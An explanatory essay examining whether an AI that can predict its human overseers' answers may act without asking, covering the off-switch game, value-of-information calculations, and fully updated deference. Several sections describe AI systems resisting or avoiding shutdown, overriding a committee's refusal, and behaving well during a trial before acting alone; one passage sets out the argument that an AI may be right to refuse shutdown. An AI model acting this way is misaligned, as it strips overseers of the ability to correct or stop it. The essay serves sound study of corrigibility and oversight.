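# When an AI can predict the human overseer's answer: is the human still a check, and should a prediction take the human's place?

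## The argument that a predictable human answer is no check

Many AI safety designs require the system to wait for a person's approval before it acts. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water network, and a committee of five engineers must vote to approve any large change. The system proposes to shut a treatment plant for a week of repairs. Based on earlier votes and the members' own reports, it predicts that the committee will approve, and its predictions have matched the last 300 votes. Does the committee still need to meet, and if it does, is its vote still a check on the system?

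Companies already sell systems with an approval step of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the agent in such a system, an AI that carries out multi-step tasks, must be able to pause before a consequential action, ask a human, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's *Bedrock Agents*, for example, can ask the human to confirm an action or hand back control so that the human can change it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this human is often the agent's user, who then has to do two jobs at once.

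An overseer is the person or group whose answer an AI system must obtain or take into account, such as the committee in the water example. The committee's vote is an oversight input, a term that also covers refusals, ratings, corrections and shutdown commands. The predictor is the model that estimates how the committee would vote, and it may be part of the acting AI or separate from it. Substitution means that the AI skips the meeting and acts on the estimate.

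### The exchange under DeepMind's post

The case for letting a prediction take the human's place appears in an exchange on the forum LessWrong, under *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The post proposes combining human and AI judgments into a stronger oversight signal than either gives alone. In the paper of the same name, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found such a gain in fact-checking when they used the AI rater's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with human ones. The post also argues that people should stay involved however good AI becomes, because human values change and humans are by definition more accurate than an AI about their own values.

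Charlie Steiner, an independent writer on value learning (getting an AI to infer what people want), disagreed. Sophie Bridgers, who moved from cognitive science to DeepMind's safety team (*Scalable Oversight*, talk), replied for the authors. She granted that people can misjudge their own values, for instance under time pressure, and sketched a remedy. Selected and trained people would deliberate over a series of questions, an AI would turn their answers into a draft constitution for itself, and the people would review and criticise it.

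Steiner answered that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict it. If the prediction is accurate, then in Steiner's words "actual humans meeting in committee is unnecessary". With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

1. The AI must take the committee's answer into account before it acts.
2. The committee is a physical system, so a good enough model can predict its answer to a given proposal at a given time.
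3. The AI has such a model, and its prediction is accurate.
4. If the prediction is accurate, the AI learns nothing from the real answer and would act in the same way without it.
5. A meeting that changes neither what the AI knows nor what it does is unnecessary.
6. So the AI may treat the predicted answer as the committee's answer and act on it.

Steiner added that substitution might even be safer, because a committee in the physical world is more open to manipulation than one that exists only as a step in the AI's reasoning. This is partly right, since nobody can bribe a predicted committee or give it a forged engineering report just before a vote. But the AI still writes the proposal, and substitution probably makes it easier for the AI to manipulate the decision. It can try a thousand wordings on a predicted committee before choosing one, far more than a real committee would agree to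 consider.

Bridgers's second reply was that some human input is needed to find out whether the AI has learned what people value and predicts their answers correctly. In the water example, the evidence is 300 correct predictions. By the usual statistical standard, that is still consistent with an error rate of about 1%, and even this figure assumes that the next proposal resembles the earlier ones. Bridgers conceded that further human input can be more limited if an evaluation shows the AI to be accurate. Some would still be needed, because values change and the system may drift away from what the evaluators measured.

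Steiner and Bridgers were partly discussing different things. Steiner's AI consults a predicted committee before an important decision, while Bridgers was mainly defending human input in training, evaluation and monitoring. Still, the reply limits the argument in both settings. Steiner's claim depends on the predictions being accurate, and the most direct way to establish that is to compare them with answers that real people later gave. Even someone who accepts every premise, and so cancels many committee meetings, therefore has a reason to hold some to check the predictions.

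### Uncertainty in bits, and two useless reviewers

That an AI learns nothing from an answer it can predict is close to a theorem. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and Nautilus' *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* gives the plain reading: the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the content of a message. If an AI gives probability p to a yes from the overseer, its uncertainty about the answer is

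H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If a reviewer approves everything and the AI knows this, the AI sets p at 1, and H is 0 bits. If the reviewer decides by flipping a coin that the AI cannot see, p is one half and H is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. For a reviewer who says yes 99 times in 100, with no pattern that the AI can detect, H is about 0.08 bits.

Neither the reviewer who always says yes nor the one who flips a coin is a check. The first approves every harmful action. The second blocks half of the harmful actions but also half of the harmless ones, and if the AI can resubmit a proposal, it will get at least one approval in five tries 31 times out of 32. The AI therefore learns something from an answer only if it could not fully predict it, but what it learns may not be worth knowing.

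*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that when reviewers approve proposals as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its stated policy gives it. It asks for evidence such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests giving reviewers materially wrong proposals without warning to see whether they notice, with the action blocked before it can have any effect.

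A reviewer who rejects many requests can still be predictable, because the p in the formula is the AI's own probability, given everything it knows. Someone who refuses every purchase above $10,000 may refuse half of the requests, but an AI that knows the rule can predict every answer with certainty. "No check" can mean that the AI learns nothing from the answer or that the answer cannot stop the AI. Only the first is true in this example, since the refusals still stop the purchases.

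### What the unpredictable part contains

An answer can be both unpredictable and useful. Suppose that, on the AI's own evidence, the plant closure is as likely to be harmful as harmless. An engineer who has walked through the plant answers correctly nine times in ten, whether or not the closure is harmful. Before the engineer answers, the AI has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, as with the coin. Afterwards, its uncertainty about whether the closure is harmful falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The answer therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about whether the closure is harmful, and the remaining 0.47 bits of its unpredictability came from the engineer's errors.

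That fall of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the answer and the merits of the case. It can never exceed the AI's uncertainty about the answer, so it is zero when the answer is fully predictable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead defines a signal's value as how much it could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. Mutual information is a special case of this measure, but the general measure suits oversight better because it can account for the stakes. A rare refusal from a reviewer who nearly always approves may prevent a disaster. The off-switch game, a formal model of an AI that can leave a human able to shut it down, applies the same kind of calculation to whether the AI should ask the human.

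The part of an answer that the AI cannot predict comes from three sources. One is private knowledge, which is something true and relevant that the human knows and the AI does not, such as a cracked pipe that an engineer has seen. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this formally. The AI observes a hidden fact about how the world responds to actions, the human observes another fact that her corrections depend on, and in each round the AI either acts or asks. When it acts without asking, it does not see what she would have chosen, so it learns nothing from her about the fact only she observes.

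Another is random error, the part that varies for reasons unrelated to the merits, which accounts for all of the variation in the coin's results. For example, a member was tired or misread a table, and would have voted differently on another day.

The rest is presentation effect, the part that depends on how, when or in what words someone puts the question. An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives only a hint of how large this effect might be. Participants approved or refused an AI agent's actions during a simulated day under one of three permission set-ups. For the same seven actions, the estimated approval rate was 40% under the human-in-the-loop set-up, 46% under an automatic one, and 67% among people who had first written their own rules. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the figures for the rule-writers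 cover only the actions that their rules sent back to them for a decision, so the gap may reflect which cases reached them.

This division matters to the debate over substitution because the three parts behave differently as the predictor improves. The AI can't predict the effect of private knowledge until it finds the cracked pipe itself. Random error may shrink a little if fatigue turns out to depend on the time of day, but leaving it out of a prediction loses nothing of value. The presentation effect surprises a predictor that knows little about the person, but an AI that models the person well and also writes the question can foresee it and choose the wording that produces a yes. A fall in the AI's uncertainty about the overseer's answer can therefore mean that it has learned what the overseer knows or that it has learned how to steer the answer, and measuring the fall in bits doesn't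 show which.

### Which answer to predict

So far "the answer" has meant the immediate answer, which is what the overseer says or clicks when asked. The considered verdict is what the overseer would say with enough time, attention and information. Much of the disagreement between Bridgers and Steiner was about the difference between the immediate answer and the considered verdict. Bridgers wanted conditions that encourage reflection over snap judgments. Steiner doubted that reflection leads to any single verdict, since people's conclusions change with what they read and how arguments are framed. Steiner also thought some snap judgments may be worth keeping.

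*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) formalizes the considered verdict as the score a rater would give if she had all the information the AI has, and takes that score as its target. One of its examples shows why a little more information may not bring her closer to it. She is choosing between two options, one of which is better on the full evidence. One fact that is easy to obtain supports the better option, another that is easy to obtain refutes the first fact, and a third restores the case for that option but is very hard to obtain. A rater who stops after two facts picks the worse option, even though she is better informed than when she started.

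People can approximate considered verdicts, but doing so takes a lot of work. *People Shaping AI* reports that in November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gave 503 people in the United States and India balanced briefings on AI agents, sessions with experts and small-group discussions. The participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but more open to them with safeguards such as requiring approval before an action becomes final. No overseer could go through this process for each action of a busy agent.

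A developer that relies on predicted answers has to decide whether to predict what overseers would say now or what they might say after long reflection. Anthropic (2026) instructs its model Claude to avoid actions that its overseers have prohibited "or would prohibit if asked". Claude is also to work from its best guess about their current wishes, rather than from conclusions they have not yet reached, and to check in when uncertain. Other procedures, such as counterfactual oversight, in which an AI acts on what the overseer would say if asked, require the same decision.

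The choice also matters for Bridgers's question about accuracy. The committee can test a prediction of its immediate answer by holding the meeting and comparing the two, but there may be no event against which to test a prediction of its considered verdict. Steiner goes further in the essay *Goodhart*, arguing that even the exact state of a person's brain leaves room for different inferences about what that person wants. If that is right, a correct prediction of every vote the committee will ever cast could still leave open what its members want.

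### Learning nothing, acting alone, removing the human

The argument that the committee need not meet because the AI can predict its vote conflates three claims. One is that the AI learns nothing from the vote. This follows if the prediction is certain and correct, but it applies only to this AI and this vote. The city's managers, who can't predict the vote, may learn a good deal from it.

Even if an AI can predict the human's answer, it can act just as well without asking only if it also obeys a predicted "no". A real committee may hold the keys to the valves, in which case its refusal works whatever the AI is trying to do. Bridgers warned in the exchange that a system that predicts human preferences perfectly could also deceive, and could behave differently in use than in training. Such a system would treat an accurate prediction of a refusal mainly as a reason not to ask.

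However accurately an AI predicts the human's answer, accuracy alone does not establish permission to remove the human. Pollsters can sometimes call an election weeks ahead, but the winner still takes office because of the votes. Similarly, if a rule lets an agent resume only on an explicit, recorded decision, a forecast of that decision does not satisfy the rule, because nobody has decided yet. The city could change the rule to let a forecast count, but that is the city's choice to make, however well the AI predicts the committee.

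## What asking is worth to an AI that can predict the answer

Decision theory puts a number on what an AI loses by acting without the overseer's answer. The value of information is the expected result of the best decision the AI could make after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best decision it could make now. If y is a possible answer, p(y) its probability and U(a) how well action a turns out, then

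value of asking = Σ p(y) · max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers and each maximum over the available actions. For each answer the AI works out what it would then do and how well it could expect that to go, and it weights the result by the probability of that answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this formula to decide when a language-model agent should put a question to its user.

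If the AI already knows that the answer will be yes, the sum has a single term with probability 1. Hearing the yes doesn't change the AI's expectations, so the difference is zero. Steiner is right to this extent. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives one other case in which the value is zero, when every possible answer would lead to the same act. If the water system would close the plant whatever the engineer said, her opinion has no value to it, however hard it is to predict.

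In all other cases the value is positive. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. An AI that has the answer can still do what it would have done without it, and sometimes the answer points to something better. The proof assumes that asking takes no time or resources and changes nothing else. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Asking an overseer can similarly go wrong if a pipe bursts while the committee deliberates.

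A highly predictable answer can still be worth a lot. Suppose that the water committee would rightly refuse one proposed closure in 100 and that the AI cannot tell which one. An acceptable closure has a value of 10, and one the committee would refuse has a value of −500. Acting without a vote yields an average of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 per proposal, while holding the vote yields 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The vote roughly doubles the expected value, even though the AI has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its outcome.

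### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this reasoning to an AI that could prevent a human from stopping it. A robot is considering an action whose benefit to the human is U, which may be negative. The robot's only goal is to benefit her. She knows U and the robot does not, though it has a belief about how likely each value is. The robot moves first and has three options:

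- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which brings U.
- It can switch itself off, which brings 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which brings U, or switches the robot off, which brings 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its benefit is U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the average value of waiting. The second is the best the robot can do alone, which is to act if it expects U to be positive and switch itself off otherwise.

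Theorem 1 covers a human who judges perfectly, approving the action exactly when U is at least zero. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Acting alone brings an expected value of G − L, where G is the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good and L is the expected harm from the cases where it is bad. Waiting brings G, because the human blocks all the bad cases. A robot that would otherwise act therefore gains L by waiting, and one that would otherwise switch itself off gains G. Δ is the smaller of G and L.

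This also shows why the incentive disappears as the robot becomes certain. A robot that knows the action is good has no L left to save, and one that knows it is bad has no G to gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for bell-shaped beliefs with several different means, and in every case it falls to zero as the spread of the belief does. When the robot is fully certain and the human is a perfect judge, waiting and acting come out equal. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe such a robot as indifferent, as long as asking is free. It already knows how she will respond, so it has no reason to ask and no reason not to. (Writers on AI shutdown call the loss of this incentive the problem of fully updated deference.)

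Theorem 1 also requires the human's choice to depend on U. If she approves with a fixed probability p whatever the value of U, the expected value of waiting is p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. This is true of both useless reviewers from earlier. Waiting for the one who approves everything (p = 1) yields E[U], the same as acting at once. Waiting for the one who flips a coin (p = 1/2) yields half of E[U], so a robot that expects the action to do good would lose by asking, even though it cannot predict the coin.

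A designer might try to preserve the incentive by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the benefit the robot produces, which is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### A hotel booking

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) recounts an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it knows, the benefit to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once gives her an average benefit of 10. If Rob asks and Alice is a perfect judge, she approves 60% of the time, and the average benefit in those cases is 30, so asking gives her 18 on average, 8 more than booking at once.

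Now suppose that Rob studies Alice's past trips and rules out every value below −5, leaving a range of −5 to 60. Booking at once brings 27.5 on average and asking first brings about 27.69, so asking is now worth about 0.19.

The value of asking Alice dropped by 98%, but Rob's uncertainty about her answer dropped by only 60%, from 0.97 bits to 0.39, as the probability of a refusal went from 40% to about 8%. The value dropped more because the refusals that remain possible are the ones that matter least, sparing Alice a harm of 5 at most.

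So far Alice has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, approving a hotel she would dislike as often as she refuses one she would like. Asking now brings (1 − ε)G − εL, and its advantage over booking at once is

L − ε(G + L).

Asking is no longer worthwhile once Alice's error rate, ε, reaches L/(G + L). With the wide belief, G is 18 and L is 8, so Rob should ask unless Alice is wrong more than 31% of the time. With the narrow belief, the limit is about 0.7%. In Neth's own example, where the belief runs from −10 to 90, it is about 1.2%.

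The better the AI predicts the human's answer, the less often she can err before asking her stops being worthwhile. A person who errs 5% of the time is well worth asking in Russell's version of the story, but not after Rob has studied her trips, even though she is exactly as reliable as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that in the limit, where the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

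The highest human error rate at which asking still helps falls as the AI becomes more confident about whether the action is good, but a narrow belief does not always make it confident. If Rob's belief ran from −5 to 5, asking would be worth 1.25 and would help at any error rate below 50%. An AI that knows a decision is close should still ask someone who is right slightly more often than not, at least when asking takes no time or effort.

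### Listening and obeying

Good's theorem implies that free information never makes an AI expect to do worse, yet in the hotel example a little human error makes asking the worse choice. Neth explains that asking in the off-switch game means deferring, so Rob must follow Alice's answer once it hears it. If Rob could hear the answer and then decide for itself, it would never expect to do worse by asking.

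This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI can be willing to ask and still act against the answer. If Rob has Neth's belief from −10 to 90 and Alice answers wrongly 2% of the time, her refusal should raise his probability that she would dislike the hotel to about 84%. But the average harm if she would dislike it is 5, and the average benefit if she would like it is 45. Booking after she refuses still has an expected benefit of about 2.8, so Rob books whatever she says. An AI like this would be willing to hold the committee meeting, but would close the plant even if the committee said no.

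Part of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, because an uncertain AI would defer to people and let them correct it. Neth argues that once people can err, whether the AI defers depends on its initial belief, which may be as hard to specify as those preferences. Neth considers the reply that an AI should not always defer to people who make mistakes. That seems right when the AI's initial belief is reasonable, but when it is not, the same calculation leads the AI to ignore people who are correct.

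### Theorem 2 and the toddler in the car

An error rate that is the same for every decision is not very realistic, since people make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, who approves with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

When β is close to zero she is a perfect judge, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin flip. They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 then splits the incentive to wait into two parts:

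Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

The variance σ² measures how uncertain the robot is about the benefit. π′ is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, so E[π′] measures how closely the human's answers follow the merits, averaged over the values of U that the robot thinks possible. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction C, in which the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. |μ| is the size of the benefit or harm that the robot expects from the action. The first part is what the robot gains because corrections are not random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were.

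The formula follows because E[π(U)U] equals μE[π] + σ²E[π′] when U is normally distributed. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted without asking and received μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′] minus μ times the probability that the human says no, which in this case is the probability of a correction.

Suppose Rob's belief is bell-shaped, with the same mean and spread as in Russell's example, so that μ is 10 and σ is about 29. With a perfect judge, the first part is about 10.8. She overrides Rob 36% of the time, so the second part is 3.6, and asking is worth 10.8 − 3.6 = 7.2, close to the 8 found earlier. If the reviewer flips a coin instead, π′ is zero and she overrides Rob half the time, so asking loses 5.

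Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a "completely predictable" human, such as one who almost always presses the switch, weakens the robot's incentive to wait. They mean someone who gives the same answer whatever the merits, so that π′ is close to zero. A perfect judge is also predictable, but only to someone who knows U. The robot in the game doesn't know U, so it gains from asking her.

The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool as a case where the robot should not wait. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, so σ is small. The toddler could not tell a fault in the driving from a dull stretch of road, so β is large and π′ is near zero. The second part of the formula then dominates, and the car does better by not offering the toddler an off switch. Few people would disagree, but the calculation uses the car's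 own estimates, so it would come out the same for a competent adult whom the car had mistaken for a toddler.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular formula for human error. They argue that when the human has only two possible answers, any kind of irrationality can be described by the probability of a wrong answer, which may differ between good and bad actions. The robot can then use five numbers to decide whether to ask: the probability that the action is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, the probability that the human judges a good action correctly, and the probability that the human judges a bad action correctly.

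Asking the human is better than acting at once if the harm prevented by correct refusals is greater than the benefit lost to wrong ones. Wrong approvals don't count against asking, because the robot would have taken those actions anyway.

Two reviewers with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ greatly in value. Consider a lenient reviewer who approves every good booking but catches only half of the bad ones, and a strict reviewer who catches every bad booking but refuses a third of the good ones. With Rob's wide belief, both are right 80% of the time, but asking the lenient one is worth 4 and asking the strict one is worth 2. With Rob's narrow belief, asking the lenient reviewer is still worth about 0.1, while asking the strict one loses about 9. The low tolerance for error in the hotel example comes from wrong refusals. If an AI already expects to do good and asking has no other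 downside, it can expect to lose nothing by asking someone who never blocks a good action, even if she seldom catches a bad one.

Five numbers are enough to calculate the value of asking only if, among good actions and among bad ones, the human's mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake. The noisily rational human doesn't meet this condition, because most of her mistakes concern actions whose benefit or harm is close to zero. For her, the five numbers understate the value of asking.

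### A price for each question

Asking usually has a downside, even if it only takes up the person's time. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the AI accounts for this by subtracting a fixed amount c from the value of each possible question. It asks the question with the highest result, and stops asking and acts once no result is positive.

Suppose that Alice is a perfect judge and that each question to her deducts 1 from the payoff. With the belief from −40 to 60, asking is worth 8 before the deduction, so Rob asks. As Rob rules out more of the bad outcomes, that value falls, and it reaches 1 when the belief runs from −12 to 60. From then on Rob books without asking, although at that point there is still a one in six chance that Alice would have refused. The deduction also lowers the error rate that Alice must stay below for asking to be worthwhile, from 31% to 27% with the belief from −40 to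 60.

An AI thus doesn't need to be certain of the answer to stop asking. Freedman and Gleave make the same point about a household robot, which its owner would find useless if it asked whether to shut off before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. A robot that weighs the burden of asking will sometimes act on a guess, and they doubt that this should count as a safety failure if the robot still stops when told to. They also note that people judge long plans badly. A designer can reduce these mistakes by having the robot propose one small step at a time, but then longer tasks require more questions.

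*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. A language model lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's reply to each candidate question, and estimates how much each reply would improve the agent's action. The agent asks only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the burden of asking. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied about half of users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. An agent that asked at every opportunity did about equally well but asked eleven times as many questions.

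They also tested a version that chose questions by how many bits of uncertainty about the user's intent each would remove. On ambiguous factual questions, with one of the models, this version and a similar method asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions for similar accuracy. Ordinary reasoning models, which do no such calculation, asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer, and their answers improved little, so more reasoning evidently does not lead a model to notice that it should ask. Other language models simulated all the users in these experiments, so the savings may be smaller with real people, whose replies are harder to simulate.

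These agents use the predictor to estimate whether a user's answer is worth getting, not to replace the answer. The agent then asks the user or acts on its best guess. But the estimate depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the model of the user wrongly assigns a probability of 1 to "yes", the calculated value of asking is zero, and the agent will not ask the question that would have exposed the mistake.

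### When the human also lacks information

The human in the off-switch game knows the exact benefit of the action. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, an AI has a piece of code for deleting files and knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0.

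If the AI always asks, the user does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. The user is perfectly rational in both cases, but she cannot see which code she is approving. The AI does better by not asking about legacy code because on version 1.0 she would refuse it even though it works.

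Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI loses nothing by always asking if the human observes everything it observes, and that it never needs to ask if it observes everything the human observes. The second result is the nearest formal counterpart to Steiner's argument, but its condition is demanding, and a record of correct predictions does not show that the AI meets it. Between these extremes there is no simple rule, and giving the human more information can lead the AI to ask her less often.

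An AI can also have reason to ask when it knows exactly what the person would say. In an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way and that fetching an item at high speed will probably bring down the stack. For an operator who minds such accidents, the expected result is −840, but it would be 430 if the shelf were sound. She cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. If she learns nothing about the shelf from being asked, the robot can predict her yes. Asking would lower the result by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead and the stack probably falls.

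The outcome changes if both of them understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She then learns of the hazard from the question and refuses. The robot does not know whether she minds such accidents, but it does better by asking if the chance that she does is above about 12%, which is the loss from asking divided by the harm avoided (100/840). The robot in the first version predicted her answer correctly, but she did not know about the bracket.

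## Why the AI's own estimate of the check may be wrong

Rob, the assistant in the hotel example, calculates the value of asking Alice from its own belief about what she wants, so if that belief is wrong, the value is wrong too. Once Rob believes the benefit of booking is between −5 and 60, it estimates that asking adds only about 0.19 to the average payoff. If each question deducts 1 from the payoff, Rob books without asking. But Alice lost her job last week, and someone who knew this would put the benefit between −60 and 5. On that belief, booking without asking brings −27.5 on average. Asking brings about 0.19 before the deduction, because Alice would refuse 92% of the time, so it is worth about 27.7 more than booking without asking.

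Rob expects to learn almost nothing from Alice's answer, but Rob could be wrong, because whether her answer would improve the outcome depends on Alice and the hotel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an agent overconfident in its evaluations "will be difficult to correct". They add that even a robot that knows exactly what a person wants can choose something disastrous if it doesn't know a fact about the world that the person knows.

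### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, since an AI with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this into a general objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out.

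1. An AI thinks that one of three goals, U1, U2 or U3, is the right one, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome does well on all three. The AI believes that people tend to pursue whichever goal is right, though less effectively than it could.
2. Some evidence favours U1, so the AI starts to pursue it. Its programmers then head for the shutdown button.
3. The AI concludes that U1 is wrong, and now gives U2 and U3 a probability of one half each.
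4. It compares five options, which are to carry on with U1, switch to U2, switch to U3, pursue a compromise between U2 and U3, or shut down and leave the matter to people. Shutting down can come out best.
5. The AI then considers a sixth option, which is to avoid shutdown, learn all it can about the right goal, and pursue that goal itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI would score 100 by pursuing the right goal, 0 by pursuing a wrong one and 50 by compromising, and that people would score 60 if it shut down. Shutting down then beats switching to U2 or U3 or compromising, each of which has an expected score of 50. But if watching people would let the AI identify the right goal 95% of the time, the sixth option has an expected score of 95. Expecting to learn the right goal is enough reason for the AI to resist shutdown now, even if it has learned nothing yet.

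In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an AI's three theories are that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It asks for their favourite colour, is told red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. People may do well out of this if one of the three theories is right, but the danger is that none of them is. In that case, the AI has learned everything it can from an accurate answer, but its starting assumptions left out what people really wanted, so it stops deferring exactly where it needs correction.

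A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it cannot learn the right goal by observation. Yudkowsky argues that this belief removes the AI's reason to defer. The AI was willing to shut down because it expected people's behaviour to follow the right goal, and if their behaviour does follow it, the AI can learn the goal by watching them.

### Deference or starting assumptions

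One reply is that an AI in this position may be right to refuse shutdown. If it gave the real human goal some probability at the start, a capable AI that keeps learning should find that goal and serve it better than people could, so shutting it down would be a loss by people's own standards. If the AI believes this wrongly because it has misjudged the facts, more capable AIs should make that mistake less often. The remaining case is an AI that gave the real goal no probability. On this view, that is a fault in the starting assumptions, which designers have to avoid anyway, and not a separate problem about deference.

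Critics can accept this diagnosis and still think the objection succeeds. Many researchers want an AI that accepts correction because they doubt anyone can write down assumptions that would lead an AI with unlimited evidence to infer what people really want. Uncertainty does not remove that difficulty if it leads to safe behaviour in the long run only when the assumptions are right. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help either, because the AI judges what counts as a mistake partly by those same assumptions, and the AI that makes red paperclips does not count making them as a mistake.

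The reply assumes that designers can give the real goal some probability and that the AI can reason over so many possibilities. A broad enough starting belief is fairly easy to describe but may be intractable to compute with. The critics take for granted that the AI will have almost nothing left to learn before anyone finds good enough assumptions. Someone who thinks the AI is far from that point could agree with them and still use uncertainty as a temporary safeguard.

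Astral Codex Ten published a similar disagreement between Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that the AI in the paperclip example is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He added that an AI whose goal was very slightly wrong would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be far from human values under any rule that anyone can currently state.

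The two sides mainly disagree about how likely such a failure is. Both can accept that deference based on the AI's uncertainty does not protect against every error in the assumptions behind that uncertainty.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through an example in which the programmers may have made a mistake. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns a person's goal from her behaviour. The off-switch game is built on this framework.) The AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that makes the AI count the −50 as +54.

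A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever she orders, because it expects at least 2. In 5% of cases the result is −50, so even if the result were 2 in every other case, the average would be −0.6.

Adding a shutdown command does not help. The faulty AI is still uncertain whether the action is worth 2 or 54, and it treats the overseer's order to stop as evidence about which. Both are better than the 0 it would get by stopping, so it calculates that her answer is worth nothing. In the worst case, obeying her would have prevented a loss of 50.

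Carey then hard-codes the AI to stop when told to. The human can now order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working AI yields 1 and a faulty one, which is shut down, yields 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty AI can avoid the situation in which the command works, it does so, and the average is negative again. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes a working AI shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the AI would expect from continuing helps if avoiding the command would leave it slightly worse off, but not if it would leave it slightly better off.

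Carey recommends a small shutdown module with verified code that can override the rest of the system, together with an AI that has no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not build one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has the AI pursue its ordinary task only as far as deference allows. An AI could also stop because someone asked it to, whatever it learns from the request. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that would rather keep what it has picked up on a walk but drops it when asked. Thorstad argues that an AI's goals may include respect for human preferences that outweighs its reasons to keep running. In designs like these, deference depends less on the value of asking, but designers still have to implement them correctly.

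### Correct predictions from a wrong model

An AI with a wrong model can still have a perfect record of predicting people. Carey describes an AI that follows orders for a trial period and then acts alone if its model has predicted those orders accurately. At each step the human chooses a good action over a bad one, but the AI's model represents both as the same action. The AI therefore predicts every order correctly, and after the trial it performs the bad action every time.

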